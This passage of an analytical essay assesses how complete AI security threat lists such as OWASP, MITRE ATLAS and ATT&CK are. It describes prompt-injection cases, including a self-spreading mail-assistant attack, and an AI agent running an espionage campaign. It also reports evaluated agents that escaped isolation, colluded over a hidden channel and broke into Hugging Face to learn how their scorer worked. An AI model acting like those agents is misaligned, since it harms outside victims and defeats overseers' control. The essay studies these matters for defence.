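There is a good case for removing content safety. Harmful content, such as hate speech, isn't necessarily the result of an attack on an AI system, so a "no" for ATLAS reflects a difference in scope. Cisco can reasonably argue that attackers often use prompt injection to obtain such content, and that companies have to deal with both. That supports a broader list, but it doesn't show that ATLAS fails at its own task.

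The difference between "partial" and "yes" isn't clear either. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" for agents and tools because, among other things, it includes prompt injection involving several agents. But the same report says Cisco plans to add a separate taxonomy for agents soon after publication. A reviewer from another company might have rated the framework's coverage "partial".

The "no" for ATLAS in the same row is now out of date and may never have been correct. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned reference page, lists ATLAS techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and publishing a poisoned agent tool. The page is weak evidence of how well ATLAS covers agents, but even one such technique would be hard to reconcile with a plain "no".

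### Missing threats and missing advice

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Amazon, Cisco, Google and IBM. In CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), it reviewed lists and frameworks from the point of view of people who defend AI systems. A longer version in its online repository, also titled CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, has a "What is Missing" section for each framework and names five gaps that recur:

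- a threat model for AI, including specific attack techniques
- detailed steps for responding to incidents
- links to other security frameworks
- weaknesses in the supply chain for data, code and models
- ways to monitor a model and notice when its behaviour changes

Only the first and fourth concern threats or weaknesses that a list might lack. The others concern advice. CoSAI's main criticism of ATLAS is that it documents attacks well but doesn't provide countermeasures. CoSAI also finds the MIT AI Risk Repository invaluable for discovering risks but of little help in preventing them. Defenders have good reason to want that help, but a list of threats can be complete without it, so these "gaps" are not evidence of unlisted threats.

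CoSAI also treats some differences of scope as gaps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a guide on "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting those from inside. The guide excludes recommendations on integrating AI, which CoSAI calls "a notable blind spot". The exclusion may have been a poor choice, but CISA stated it openly, so the omission fails the second of the three questions.

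CoSAI's scope is somewhat unclear. The repository version puts data privacy and misinformation out of scope, yet its examples of AI risks include the extraction of personal data and the use of AI to spread misinformation. If the review had left out membership inference, readers could have cited the document to call the omission either a gap or a deliberate exclusion.

The review may also have reported a gap that no longer existed. The repository version calls for "AI-specific ATT&CK(ATLAS) tactics" for model poisoning, prompt injection and evasion. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS is its counterpart for AI. Kiribuchi and colleagues found entries for all three attacks in ATLAS the same year. Perhaps CoSAI meant that ATT&CK should include them too, but as written, the recommendation could lead a team to repeat work MITRE had already done.

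### Names, editions and shared omissions

Different names for one threat can make a list look incomplete. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, NIST's "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe identical attacks but are listed under different attacker objectives. NIST also gives model poisoning three identifiers. Someone who searched another list for "misaligned outputs" might report a gap even though that list included the attack under prompt injection. CoSAI says teams waste time reconciling such terms instead of building defences.

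Similar names for different threats cause the opposite error, a false match. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish prompt stealing from an attack that extracts the developer's standing instructions to a model. ATLAS has an entry for extracting those instructions, which a hurried analyst could mistake for prompt stealing because both involve obtaining a prompt. The crosswalk would then show prompt stealing as covered, when it is one of the five omissions.

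Even a correct match between two lists can mislead. Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer to NIST's entry for model extraction, which makes sense because an attacker can use Rowhammer to recover a model. But Rowhammer is a method, while model extraction is a result that other methods can also produce. A query limit hinders those other methods but does nothing against Rowhammer.

Any percentage from a crosswalk also depends on how finely the reference list divides its threats. The same guide matches its single entry for prompt injection to six NIST entries, so a list with no entry for prompt injection would be missing one threat by the guide's count and six by NIST's.

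Crosswalks also go out of date. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* warns that the label LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in OWASP's 2025 edition but means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. Only the first two of the ten labels kept their meaning. A company that recorded its defences against "LLM06" in 2025 may now believe that it limited its computing costs, when it restricted what its assistant could do. Recording the edition next to each match prevents this. CoSAI's *Frameworks*, a file that supports the coalition's own mappings, records the ATLAS edition as version 5.0.1 of 15 October 2025.

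Large crosswalks take more work to keep current. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to security measures in 25 frameworks. That makes 1,275 pairs to consider, and a new edition of one framework can require rechecking up to 51 of them. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to assess gaps in coverage. An empty cell would show that a framework has no measure against a known vulnerability, but it wouldn't reveal a vulnerability missing from all four lists.

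Like a review of earlier lists, a crosswalk can't reveal a threat that all of its lists omit. Evasion has no entry among OWASP's ten, probably because it mainly concerns systems that classify things, such as spam filters. Cyber Intelligence House's post has no heading for it either, and only mentions in passing that someone could feed false sensor readings to a device. Evasion is within the post's scope, so its omission is a seventh gap, which the comparison with OWASP's list didn't find. A comparison with NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS would have found it, because both include evasion.

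CoSAI wants frameworks to converge on a single taxonomy of AI threats. This would end much of the confusion over names and help defenders who have to work with five vocabularies. But crosswalks reveal gaps only where lists differ. If every organization adopted the same taxonomy, comparing their lists would not reveal the threats it had missed.

CoSAI claims that current frameworks all neglect three things: behaviour that emerges only when people or programs interact with a model, the way models treat untrusted text as both data and instructions, and the fact that the same model can give different answers to the same input. A crosswalk is enough to cast doubt on the second claim, since OWASP and ATLAS both have entries for prompt injection, which exploits that confusion between data and instructions. The other two claims may well be right, but CoSAI could only have found those gaps by knowing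 how AI systems behave, because an omission that all the frameworks share leaves no unmatched entry in a crosswalk.

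## What do real attacks show that the lists left out?

An attack can reveal a threat that every list omits, because attackers use whatever works. Analysts can take recorded attacks, try to describe each one with an existing taxonomy, and study what won't fit. They have found real omissions this way, but they have also claimed gaps that don't hold up, because a catalogue can list an attack's method without including that attack among its examples.

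### Coding a case

Coding a case means matching it to the entries of a taxonomy. The analyst should choose cases without regard to whether they fit, and write down what happened step by step before opening the taxonomy. The analyst then looks for an entry that matches each step. Ideally, a second person codes the same cases independently, and the two compare results.

Suppose a stranger's message makes the law firm's mail assistant send a confidential file to a client, along with a copy of the stranger's instructions. The client's assistant reads the instructions and does the same to the next recipient. Someone classifying this attack under OWASP's ten headings could put the stranger's instructions under Prompt Injection and the loss of the file under Sensitive Information Disclosure, but neither heading shows that the attack spreads by itself.

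Coding can turn up three different kinds of omission:

- Missing technique: a step within the list's scope matches no entry.
- Missing case: every step matches an entry, but the catalogue has no record of this particular attack. Adding it improves the evidence without adding a threat.
- Missing connection: every step matches, but the codes leave out something important about the attack, such as how the steps fit together. This is easy to overlook because the tally shows full coverage.

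### How MITRE admits an entry

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue divides attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way to do it. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". According to SCYTHE, a security company, MITRE doesn't add techniques based on speculation.

This rule makes the entries hard to dispute, since somebody has already used each technique. It also delays them, because someone has to carry out the attack and someone else has to notice it and publish an account before MITRE can add it in a new version. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent. MITRE added the campaign in version 19, according to Hermes Codex, an unofficial blog. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates that version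 to 28 April, about five months after Anthropic's report.

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese trade report, lists prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents among the additions. OWASP had put prompt injection at the top of its list three years earlier. The delay is partly due to scope, because MITRE already had an entry for prompt injection in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems.

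ATLAS has a looser rule, which doesn't require a real attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, so a technique can be listed without having been used in one. Not all of the case studies are real attacks either. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS pages, classes one as an "exercise", in which security researchers showed that a web-reading tool could pass hostile instructions to a coding assistant. ATLAS can therefore include a threat before it harms anyone, as long as a researcher has thought of it. Readers who want only proven threats can filter by label.

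The July 2026 edition of the ATLAS file has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in the rest of the catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, reports that ATLAS accepts community submissions and has moved to monthly releases. This shortens the wait for a new edition, but it doesn't make victims notice or report attacks any sooner.

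Many recent additions concern agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for finding out how an agent is configured, taking passwords from that configuration, and collecting data from the document stores the agent consults. It also lists "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which means getting data out by having the agent use one of its own tools. The forwarded private mail in the law firm example is a case of this. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" because products had moved on from plugins.

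Some of the growth came directly from studying cases. In February 2026, MITRE investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified seven new techniques, according to the unsigned reference page *MITRE ATLAS*. The page includes a warning that some of its ATLAS figures come from a vendor, so the count of seven needs checking.

### Ninety-three threats from three sources

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. It gathered 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports on AI systems that failed or were exploited.

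The total of 93 appears to mix attacks with methods. The 26 and the 12 are attacks, while the 55 are distinct methods that the researchers' software extracted from the papers. One attack can use several methods, and several attacks can use the same method, so the total is not a count of either.

The literature search started from 14 well-known papers. A language model expanded the researchers' first query, which then returned 4,820 articles, and the researchers randomly sampled 300. Software searched these for relevant passages, ranked them, and gave the 50 most relevant documents to GPT-4o. The model listed the attack methods, the vulnerabilities and the stages of development at which the attacks took place. To limit invented answers, the researchers tied its output to the retrieved text.

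A random sample of 300 articles is large enough to show which threats researchers write about most, but it can easily miss rare ones. If only five of the 4,820 articles describe a threat, the chance that the sample misses all five is about 73% ((1 − 300/4,820)⁵ ≈ 0.73). Threats that few people have written about are probably also the ones ATLAS is most likely to lack.

The way the team filtered the incident database was a bigger problem. A keyword search for terms such as "attack" returned 254 records. The researchers kept the 18 that matched a tactic or technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and had 12 left after removing duplicates. Most of the 236 they dropped were probably irrelevant, since "attack" appears in reports on all sorts of subjects, but the filter would also have removed any record of an unlisted technique. The 12 could only be missing cases of tactics or techniques already listed,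 and Foundjem and colleagues do present them as additions to ATLAS's case studies.

Some of the cases are themselves doubtful. They include a theft from a cryptocurrency fund and a bank fraud that used a cloned voice, neither of which is clearly an attack on an AI system. Two others appear to describe the same experiment, in which researchers used stickers on a road to mislead a Tesla.

One of the 12 incidents shows how coding can omit an attack's purpose. Tek Fog was an app that operators in India reportedly used to spread propaganda, push topics into social media trends and take over inactive WhatsApp accounts. The researchers coded it as establishing accounts, using valid accounts, using a pre-trained model and removing data. All four codes may be right, but they don't show that the purpose was to manipulate public opinion. ATLAS may reasonably leave that purpose out of scope, in which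 case the incident is a poor test of its coverage.

Foundjem and colleagues also name three threats that they consider to be beyond ATLAS's coverage. Here they are beside the closest ATLAS entries, with the 12 incidents added for comparison:

| Claimed gap | Closest entry in ATLAS | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing models through commercial language-model services | Extracting a model by querying it | A case |
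| Leaks of data that a model memorized in training | Data leakage from language models | A case |
| Using a model's own comparisons of answers to improve an attack | Jailbreaks; crafting adversarial data | Perhaps a sub-technique |
| Twelve attacks from the AI Incident Database | Various, some of them in ATT&CK | Cases |

The third claim is the strongest, because having the target help improve the attack is a distinct method that a defender might want to watch for. Whether it deserves its own entry depends on how finely a catalogue divides its techniques, the problem Bishop and Bailey raised. I would not count the other two as missing techniques, and the researchers themselves match an example of model extraction to ATLAS.

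That match gives the technique's code as EXF-T1041, but technique codes in MITRE's data file begin with "AML". In another example, GPT-4o's recorded reasoning supports a label by noting that "IMP-T1645" exists in ATLAS, but that code has the wrong form too. If a language model invents a matching entry, the false match hides a gap, so someone has to look up every match in the catalogue itself.

The study does report GPT-4o's accuracy on a related task, sorting 200 known software flaws into eight threat classes. A smaller model made the first attempt and GPT-4o rechecked the doubtful answers. This raised the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, from 0.71 to 0.87. However, all eight classes came from existing catalogues, and the models had to choose among them, so they couldn't identify a new class.

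The team also used an old copy of ATLAS. It had 14 tactics. ATLAS now has 16, and MITRE's file dates one to April 2024 and another to October 2025, so the copy was probably more than a year out of date when the paper appeared. The copy had 91 techniques and sub-techniques, and there are now 170 if EC-Council's figure includes both. Even if a technique was missing from the team's copy, the claim would need checking against the current edition.

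### 832 accounts that all fit

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had much better access to its cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the attack methods from the summaries, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. They used ATT&CK instead of ATLAS because these attacks were carried out with AI.

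The 13,873 recorded observations covered 482 different techniques and all 14 of the tactics that ATT&CK then had, and every observation fitted an existing category. Guru and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ATT&CK had no code for what made the most dangerous attackers dangerous, which was an AI agent's ability to carry out a whole attack without human direction, choosing each step based on what it found.

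The main example is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques didn't make GTG-1002 stand out. It got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale because its operators had built software that let Claude run tools, examine the results and decide what to do next.

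Suppose two intruders each find the valid accounts on a network, move to another server and copy its files. ATT&CK gives both attacks the same three codes, even if one intruder asks a model for advice at every step and types the commands, while the other starts an agent and leaves it to run unattended.

This looks more like a missing dimension than a missing technique. Lindqvist and Jonsson classified intrusions by technique and by result, and one could add a third dimension for who chose each step. Guru and colleagues propose something similar, "cross-cutting categories" for autonomous behaviour. MITRE could instead add a technique called "autonomous orchestration". That would be easier for people who count techniques, but it would list the organization of an attack alongside the steps being organized.

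I think Anthropic has the better case for recording autonomy somewhere, because an agent can work faster than a person and attack many targets at once, which affects how quickly defenders must respond. There is a fair argument that autonomy falls outside ATT&CK's scope, since ATT&CK describes what attackers do to a system, and a stolen password is stolen whether a person or a program took it.

The statistics only partly support the argument. Risk scores were weakly correlated with the number of techniques (*r* = 0.27), so technique count accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account, adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Counting techniques is therefore a poor way to judge risk as Anthropic defines it, but these figures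 don't show that autonomy explains the rest of the variation. One of the three components of Anthropic's score is how much the model contributed to the harm, so an attack run largely by a model was likely to score high. Most of the evidence that autonomy matters comes from the investigation of one campaign.

The perfect fit is also weaker evidence of ATT&CK's coverage than it seems. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger number because it had enough detail to map their activity onto ATT&CK. Accounts whose behaviour was hard to describe in ATT&CK's terms may have been less likely to be chosen. This filter is much milder than dropping every record that doesn't match, but it also favours a better fit.

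Version 18 was already out of date when the report came out on 3 June 2026. Version 19 had added "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", which record that an attacker used AI but not who decided on the next step. The two additions that 三村 names in version 20 don't record this either. Anthropic says it is discussing the problem with MITRE.

New editions also complicate repeat studies. The most common tactic in Anthropic's data was Defense Evasion, which 84.4% of the accounts used. Version 19 split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so anyone comparing next year's accounts with these would first have to recode the old ones.

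### Did the lists foresee the Hugging Face attack?

Both studies reviewed many past attacks. Another way to test a list is to take one surprising incident and check what the list contained before it happened.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. An independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

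Three lists that already existed are worth checking. OWASP had published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the separate list for agents, in December 2025. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, the reference page, ATLAS had gained a technique called "Escape to Host" in February 2026, for breaking out of a restricted environment through an agent's tools. The MIT AI Risk Repository had its subdomain for multi-agent risks. The matches below are my own reading, mainly of headings:

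| Feature of the incident | OWASP's agentic list | ATLAS | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted outside their authorized task | Rogue Agents | Unclear: no outside attacker | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Isolation failed | Partial: Unexpected Code Execution | Escape to Host | Partial: dangerous capabilities |
| Agents communicated through an unauthorized channel | Partial: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | No clear entry | Multi-agent risks |
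| Hundreds of agents joined one attack | Partial: Rogue Agents | No clear entry | Multi-agent risks |
| Agents broke into another company | Partial: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Several, if the agents count as the adversary | Partial: cyberattacks, under misuse by people |
| Agents wanted to understand the scorer | Partial: Rogue Agents | No clear entry | Partial: AI pursuing its own goals |

OWASP and MIT have at least a partial match for every feature. ATLAS does worse because of how it defines an attack. All 16 of its tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is", and here no outside adversary had taken control of the agents. A coder could treat the agents themselves as the adversary, and several ATLAS tactics would then apply, including Lateral Movement (moving from one system to another). MITRE could also reasonably say that ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and that AI systems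 that attack on their own initiative belong in another catalogue.

Saying that OWASP and MIT foresaw the incident would give them too much credit, because the broader an entry is, the more incidents it seems to predict. "Rogue Agents," for example, would also fit a mail assistant that deleted its owner's messages for no reason. The heading "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" might even have misled an evaluation team. The team would probably have checked whether outsiders could tamper with the approved channels, but the agents had found a channel of their own.

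A list can have an entry for each part of an attack without describing the combination. In this incident, agents under test secretly cooperated and attacked an outside company to learn how their own test worked. No heading in the three lists describes that. A list could hardly include every combination, since 170 techniques can form 14,365 pairs and 804,440 sets of three, so somebody has to pick out the plausible ones and write them up as scenarios. One of the MIT repository's sources, the report on multi-agent risks that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced, had already named one part of this incident, collusion between agents.

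A single famous incident is weak evidence of what a list covers, because anyone who matches the two afterwards already knows what to look for. A fairer test would use the edition that was current before the attack and ask people to match a mix of real and invented incidents to its categories, without telling them which were real. If the "Rogue Agents" category also fitted nearly all the invented incidents, its match with the real attack would mean little.

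### What incident records leave out

Attacks can reveal gaps only if someone detects them. Anthropic found the accounts it studied through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the study misses any misuse that escaped both, as well as anything attackers did with other companies' models. Detection also changes over time. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

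Even a detected attack may be recorded without its most important feature. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Someone who classified the incident between those dates could not have known that it came from an evaluation. Unless that person updated the record later, it would be of little use to anyone studying autonomous agents.

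Victims also choose what to report. According to Foundjem and colleagues, the AI Incident Database relies on verified incidents from news outlets such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. If a company quietly repairs its mail assistant, journalists won't hear about the attack. Suppose there are 100 attacks of each of two kinds. Victims notice 60 of the first kind and report half, which makes 30 records. They notice 10 of the second and report one in five, which makes 2. The second kind is just as common but looks rare, and someone compiling a threat list may not think two cases justify a new entry.

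The categories affect what people write down. If an incident form has a field for ATT&CK techniques, the person filling it in will look for techniques and may never mention that an AI agent chose them. A later analyst finds no recorded cases of autonomous attacks and sees no reason to add a category for them. Writing a free-text account before choosing the codes helps prevent this. The account also lets analysts recode old incidents when a new category appears, which they can't do if only the codes survive.

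## What do outside critics find, and what do they overlook?

Compilers often publish a list, such as the 21-heading one, and ask readers what is missing. They usually reason that spotting an omission is easier than writing the list. This is true in one sense, since a compiler has to think of every threat and a critic needs to find only one that the compiler forgot. But compilers may also take a shortage of complaints as a sign that little is missing, which is sound only if readers can tell how much a list leaves out. Psychologists tested this in the 1970s with a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and found that readers judged the omissions poorly.

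### The car that wouldn't start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, like an attack tree with a failure at the top instead of an attacker's goal. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how changes to such a diagram affect people's judgements. They described the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of how people perceive risk.

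The full tree had six branches, each with specific causes underneath, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree 1 (29) | Pruned tree 2 (26) |
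|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The last row adds the removed branches to the original "all other" figure. For the first pruned tree, that is 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8. Readers of the full tree had assigned 39 percentage points to the removed branches, but "all other" rose by only 6.2 points, or 16% of what it should have gained. On the second pruned tree, it gained 14.9 of 53.3 points (28%). The students assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

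A second study found the same thing, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If threat lists have the same effect, a manager who reads a short one may think the product is safer than it is.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. "All other" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1%, but it reached only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made 41% of the needed adjustment and the students only 16%, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Expert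 reviewers are therefore worth having, but a list may be incomplete even if they don't notice anything missing.

### How far the result carries over

The "should have been" figures are right only if readers of the full tree judged the proportions correctly, and they may not have. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge a possibility more likely when its description breaks it into parts, and less likely when its alternatives are broken into parts. The full tree may therefore have led readers to overestimate the branches that the pruned trees lacked. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on what the diagram includes, but it doesn't measure how often the ignition is to blame.

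Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the students' mistake: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that the missing causes don't come to mind. Ambiguity means that readers aren't sure where one branch ends and another begins. A bad cable between the battery and the starter could go under either, so someone whose tree lacks the starting system might reasonably put it under the battery. Credibility means that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They had some reason to, because the instructions called the branches "major deficiencies". To tell the explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

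All three could affect someone reviewing a threat list. The compiler can ask about particular areas to help with availability and define terms clearly to help with ambiguity. Telling reviewers that the draft certainly has omissions should help with credibility. These measures take so little effort that the compiler can use all of them without knowing which problem matters most.

A bigger difficulty in applying the experiment to critics is that the students gave percentages and didn't have to name missing branches. A student who gave "all other" 14% might still have said "ignition" if somebody had asked what the tree left out. The study is good evidence that readers underestimate how much is missing, but only indirect evidence about whether they can find what is missing.

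### Reading the draft first or listing first

A critic can read a draft and look for omissions, or list threats before seeing the draft and then compare the two. The second approach takes longer, and most of the critic's entries will duplicate the draft's. But the critic starts from the product instead of someone else's categories, so they won't overlook a missing category just because the draft looks tidy.

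Suppose a draft has 20 omissions, and each critic who lists threats independently, before reading the draft, has a 30% chance of naming each of them. Five such critics would together find about 17 (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). If reading the draft first lowered the chance to 20%, five critics would find about 13 (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that what one critic misses is unrelated to what the others miss, which is least plausible for people who have just read the same draft.

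Critics have to read the draft to notice entries that are badly worded, duplicate others or cover less than their titles suggest. Compilers can get both kinds of criticism from the same people by asking for their independent lists of threats before showing them the draft, because lists written after reading it would not be independent.

### What readers added to one list

The forum LessWrong has an unusually open record of a list and its critics. In March 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, spent a couple of hours listing causes of existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, and asked whether he had missed anything important. The list, *The main sources of AI risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019), covers much more than security. He hoped that if nothing on it happened, most of the risk would be gone, as far as anyone could tell.

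*The Main Sources of AI Risk?* shows dated additions, credits for some of them, and the comments, so readers can follow several suggestions from proposal to outcome:

| Suggested omission | Who raised it | Outcome | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people and many AI systems have to get along, even if one AI can serve one person well | William Saunders | Added June 2019 | Dai called it a good point |
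| Nobody knows how to give an AI agent any real-world goal | Michael Cohen | Added June 2019 | Dai wasn't sure an existing entry covered it |
| A group with a narrow range of values controls the AI | William Saunders | Added June 2019 | None |
| AI systems commit themselves to threats or promises too early | Daniel Kokotajlo | Added February 2020 | The list allows overlap |
| An AI learns human values but loses them when its picture of the world changes | A commenter | No entry | None |
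| "Something we haven't thought of" | A commenter | No entry | None |

Dai added four entries to the list in June 2019. He had thought of one after publishing it, and readers suggested the other three. Each suggestion took about a paragraph, which supports the claim that critics can easily find individual omissions.

Some of these may not have been gaps. Cohen's suggestion began as a complaint about the wording of Dai's entry on "misspecified or incorrectly learned goals". He argued that even if we had a box that displayed the true amount of good in the world, we wouldn't know how to build an agent that increased the number instead of tampering with the camera that reads it. He asked whether the entry was meant to include this problem. Dai didn't know, but agreed that it deserved its own entry and asked Cohen to suggest a wording. Cohen's suggestion may therefore have split an existing entry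 rather than added a new threat.

Kokotajlo said that existing entries mostly covered his suggestion. Dai had allowed overlap from the start and gave some causes their own number only to make them more noticeable. Allowing overlap makes suggestions easy to accept, so the number of additions is a poor measure of how incomplete the original was.

Three years earlier, one commenter had made his own map of AI failures, which he thought now had about 100 entries. He had sorted them by what the AI does, whereas Dai's list consisted mostly of causes. His examples included a war between two AI systems, an AI that blackmails humanity with a doomsday weapon, and limited AI that helps people make biological weapons. In August 2021, Dai added an entry on AI tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper to build, but without crediting anyone, so it is unclear whether the comment influenced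 it. Many of the other commenters argued about Dai's entries by number. This is what we would expect if reading a list first keeps critics within its categories, though one thread is not enough to show that it does.

One commenter suggested adding "something we haven't thought of", which would have given the list a catch-all category. The same commenter proposed looking for simple safeguards that deal with several entries at once, because fixing each one separately would be like "overfitting to the list". This resembles Bishop's idea of preventing the conditions that many vulnerabilities share. The commenter's example of such a safeguard was an AI that inspects code for harm before running it. Someone else objected that a thorough inspection might be as dangerous as running the code.

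The list eventually ran short of editors. Dai said he was too easily distracted for long-term upkeep, and Kokotajlo, who had offered to maintain it, became a coauthor in January 2020. Kokotajlo later wrote that becoming a coauthor hadn't motivated him and that he hadn't done the "thorough encyclopedic accounting" he had planned. *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, a later copy of the page, includes an offer from another reader who had built a prototype wiki for it. The last dated addition is still from August 2021. A newcomer could take the lack of recent changes to mean that critics had nothing left to add.

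### Issue trackers and comment letters

OWASP invites criticism of its list for language-model applications through a public repository on GitHub, a site where people develop software together. Critics can open an issue, which is a public post that others can answer, or send a pull request, which is a proposed edit that the maintainers can accept or reject. They can also discuss the list on Slack.

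An issue tracker is a good way to follow an omission from complaint to revision, because the discussion and the edited text can stay linked. This works only if the maintainers give a reason when they close an issue. The repository's front page limits the scope to language-model applications, so they can reject a suggestion about power stations without seeming to make up a reason. The tracker gives people a way to object, but its existence doesn't show that anyone with the relevant knowledge has done so.

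The format also favours some critics over others. OWASP describes its main audience as developers, data scientists and security experts, who probably find a pull request convenient. A receptionist at the law firm who saw the mail assistant send one client's details to another probably wouldn't open an issue about it.

NIST publishes drafts of its guidance and takes comments by letter. People who write letters are less likely to have read one another's criticism first, so their comments should be more independent than replies in a thread. The disadvantage is that 30 people may make the same point, which happens less on issue trackers and forums.

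A letter also records only what someone asked for. Readers can look for its effect by comparing the draft with the next version, but a matching change might have been someone else's idea. Publishing a decision on each comment would let readers see what effect it had. The MIT repository shows how much outsiders can contribute, since 31 of its 74 sources came from later suggestions.

### A critic with a list to promote

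Eugene Neelou, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI security company Adversa AI, commented on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft* (Neelou), he made three recommendations, and the reference he gave for each is revealing:

- Make threat modelling a separate item, with a reference to MITRE's ATLAS.
- Expand the item on security testing, with a reference to Adversa's own top ten AI vulnerabilities.
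- Link the framework to NIST's earlier work on cybersecurity, with a reference to Adversa's own security lifecycle.

The first is a plausible omission. Neelou argued that the relevant part of the draft covered a system's purpose and unintended failures but hardly mentioned attackers. Anyone can check that claim by reading the draft, regardless of who employs Neelou.

The second needs more caution. Neelou called Adversa's list "unbiased and science-based" and said it drew on an analysis of 5,000 academic works. If NIST had endorsed it, a government framework would have directed organizations to a list controlled by one security company. Reading so many papers may well reduce the compilers' personal bias, but the list would still reflect the biases of the literature.

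The list is reasonable for its time. Of the seven attacks that recur in such lists, it omits only prompt injection and theft of model weights, and its entry on "Reprogramming" (making a system carry out unintended tasks) is close to prompt injection. Omitting prompt injection is understandable because the letter dates from 2022, before OWASP's first list, but the omission would still have left a gap in any testing programme that used the ten entries as its baseline.

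Commercial interest isn't a good reason to ignore a critic. Companies that test AI systems see weaknesses that others don't, and few people write detailed comments without some interest in the subject. A compiler should judge the criticism that a draft leaves out attackers separately from a request to use the critic's own list, and can accept the criticism without adopting the list. Asking commenters to state their interests makes this easier.

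### Who stays silent

The reasons people don't comment are partly guesswork, because nobody can count unwritten comments. Some victims don't know that an AI system caused their problem, and many who do have never heard of OWASP or NIST. Attackers know which methods work but would lose by publishing them. An engineer at the law firm's supplier may have seen an attack succeed but be unable to mention it because of a confidentiality agreement. Taxonomy compilers could let such people describe the type of attack anonymously, without naming the product, though anonymous claims are harder to check.

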